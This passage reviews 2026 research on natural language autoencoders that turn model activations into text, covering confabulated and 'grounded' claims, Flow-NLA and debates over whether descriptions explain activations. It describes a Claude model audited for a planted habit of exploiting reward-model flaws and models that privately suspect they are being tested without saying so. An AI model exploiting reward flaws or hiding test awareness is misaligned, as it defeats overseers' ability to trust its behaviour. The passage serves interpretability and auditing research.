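Low accuracy is also not inevitable. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme and 24 per cent of claims about details were true. This NLA's explained variance was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA.

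### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests which claims in a description a reconstruction depends on by changing one claim at a time and rebuilding the activation. The score is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no closer to the original activation than to an unrelated one. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold, usually 0.05.

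A grounded claim can be false. In one example, a small network trained on artificial stories had processed the part of a story where Mia is in a forest with a compass, but not the end, where she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror and would paint and find a shell. This description scored 0.94. The table sorts the claims in this description, plus "forest", which comes from a better description of the same story.

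| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "forest": correct, and the reconstruction depends on it | "market", "mirror", "paint": codes |
| Not grounded | "Mia": correct, but the reconstruction barely depends on it | "shell": an invention with no effect |

Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14. The activation could not contain painting, because the network had not yet read about it, so the verbalizer's word "paint" evidently conveyed something else.

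Dingeto confirmed this by giving the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. For the parts of the stories where codes had developed, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Such codes developed in all five runs with standard training.

By contrast, the published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions were grounded. This is a lower bound, because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the flipping test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would still be below 10 per cent.

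Dingeto first made the edits with a language model, but it often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which inflated the grounded share about sevenfold.

This NLA's score seems to depend mostly on the general topic. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89 per cent of the score, while descriptions with their content words masked kept 4 per cent. Probes could recover few specific facts from the activations, so the verbalizer was probably inventing many details. Even when an activation does contain a detail, that detail may account for very little of the activation's variance, in which case getting it wrong barely lowers the score.

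Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims improved the measure used as the reward but did not change the results of the separate test of individual claims.

Dingeto had more success changing the network under study. The method, RECAP, trains simple classifiers alongside the network so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, the codes disappeared and verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6 to 44 per cent.

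RECAP also makes it easier to check descriptions without relying on reconstruction. A separate probe on Pythia's activations ranked a true claim above a false one about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. But RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. A fact that is easy to read from the activations may also not affect the network's behaviour.

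### Unsupported detail during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found an increase in unsupported claims, which they define as claims that the source text neither states nor implies. These made up 78 to 84 per cent of claims in their own NLAs and 76 to 93 per cent in four that Anthropic had published.

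Many of the details that the NLA invents resemble the true ones. A text about the singer Jonn Hart gave his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

An unsupported claim can still be right about the network. "Rabbit" does not appear in the first line of the carrot couplet, so a description that mentions it could count as unsupported even though the model was about to write the word. These percentages therefore measure agreement with the input text, and they may penalise an NLA for reporting what an auditor wants to know. This is unlikely to explain the three different wrong names for the same singer.

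Lek and colleagues also identified information that the usual reward ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with length one. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to choose a single direction. If it guesses right, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the smallest expected error is

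2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. The word "horizontal" leaves this average at zero, so a verbalizer earns nothing for supplying it.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can tell from the description "horizontal" that the original points right. The reward combines the errors at many levels of noise.

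The table gives percentages for the two methods, with the usual reward before each arrow and Flow-NLA after it. Classification and behaviour both measure how well a language model can answer questions from the description alone. The classification questions are about properties of the text, and the behaviour questions are about whether the network will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

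| Network | Unsupported claims | Classification | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 → 71.9 | 79.7 → 80.3 | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 → 60.8 | 84.2 → 83.8 | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 → 72.8 | 77.5 → 78.4 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims without a consistent loss of useful information, but most claims were still unsupported. Its reward depends only on the activation, so false statements that help remove noise are still rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the new reward, because the runs also differed in other ways.

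### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, described it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction does not justify this description. Their example is a text that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. The verbalizer could then replace the part about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be little or no worse.

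The deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covered only claims about the input text, so it does not answer this objection. In a more relevant experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

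Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may just carry the content of the edit, much as a new instruction would. I see no way for the experiment to rule this out, because the same vector might have pushed the model towards odd numbers even if the original description had been wrong.

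 The edit also shows more about the reconstructor, which turned the words into a vector, than about the verbalizer, which wrote the original description.

The same disagreement affects efforts to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, which matters for safety. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions mentioned a test in two of 50 transcripts (4 per cent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Mentions also tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

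These results show that the descriptions track a real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only responded to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. They propose using interventions to test a sample of claims about an activation's role, and reporting such claims separately from claims that only identify the activation. They also want stricter checks where a mistake would have serious consequences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise confirming descriptions by other methods, but this is hardest for hidden goals and deception, because an auditor of a real model has no known answer to check against.

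### Whether descriptions reveal more than the input text

An accurate description tells an auditor nothing new if it only repeats what the network has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two older methods for this problem. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary prompt. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64 per cent with activations from a Llama 3 model, and Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. The same Llama model also averaged 64 per cent when it had only the text.

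Li and colleagues then trained a network on facts about invented people, which the verbalizer could not know. Neither method got any answers right. When they reversed the roles, the verbalizer gave the invented answers between 12 and 50 per cent of the time, even though the network under study had never learned them. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

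Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, whose verbalizers start as copies of the network they describe. These verbalizers share the network's knowledge, but it is harder to tell whether their statements come from the activation or from their own weights. The problem arises in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a Claude model with a planted habit of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An AI agent with an NLA could find the cause of the habit without access to the training data, while an SAE gave no reliable benefit.

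The NLA's verbalizer was a copy of the audited model, so its descriptions may have drawn on information about the flaws that was already in its weights. However, descriptions from an NLA for a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activations did matter. The information would be useful to an auditor in either case.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a description can contain information absent from the text. The study used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. The verbalizers came from NLAs for the original models and were not trained on the versions with secrets. On identical text that contained none of the three words, the descriptions named a model's own secret at between 12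 and 25 per cent of positions, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8 per cent.

The text and the verbalizer's knowledge were the same for models that shared a base model, so they can't explain this difference, and the word must have come from the activations. However, a secret planted by narrow training may be unusually easy to read from activations, so the success rate may not apply to what a model learns in ordinary training.

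Descriptions also become more useful for prediction as an NLA trains. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability a language model assigned to the right answer when given the matching description with the probability when given the other text's description. After the initial summaries, the matching description typically made the right answer two to three times as probable. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, this ratio rose to between three and 11. The descriptions therefore contain more than the general topic, although anyone with the original text could answer the same questions.

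The advantage can vanish when a predictor already has the text, as it did in the tests of natural behaviour by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. The predictor did use the NLA's descriptions. Some revealed associations that the model had memorised, but others misled the predictor and cancelled the gain.

### Use in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. This takes a lot of computation, since their NLAs write about 500 tokens for every activation. Torrielli and colleagues reduced the computation by choosing which positions to describe from the structure of the conversation, such as who is speaking and where each turn begins. On three of their four datasets, describing 5 per cent of positions was about 96 per cent as successful at finding a description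 of the threat as describing them all.

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a foreign speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, but they consider it infeasible to describe every token during a production training run.
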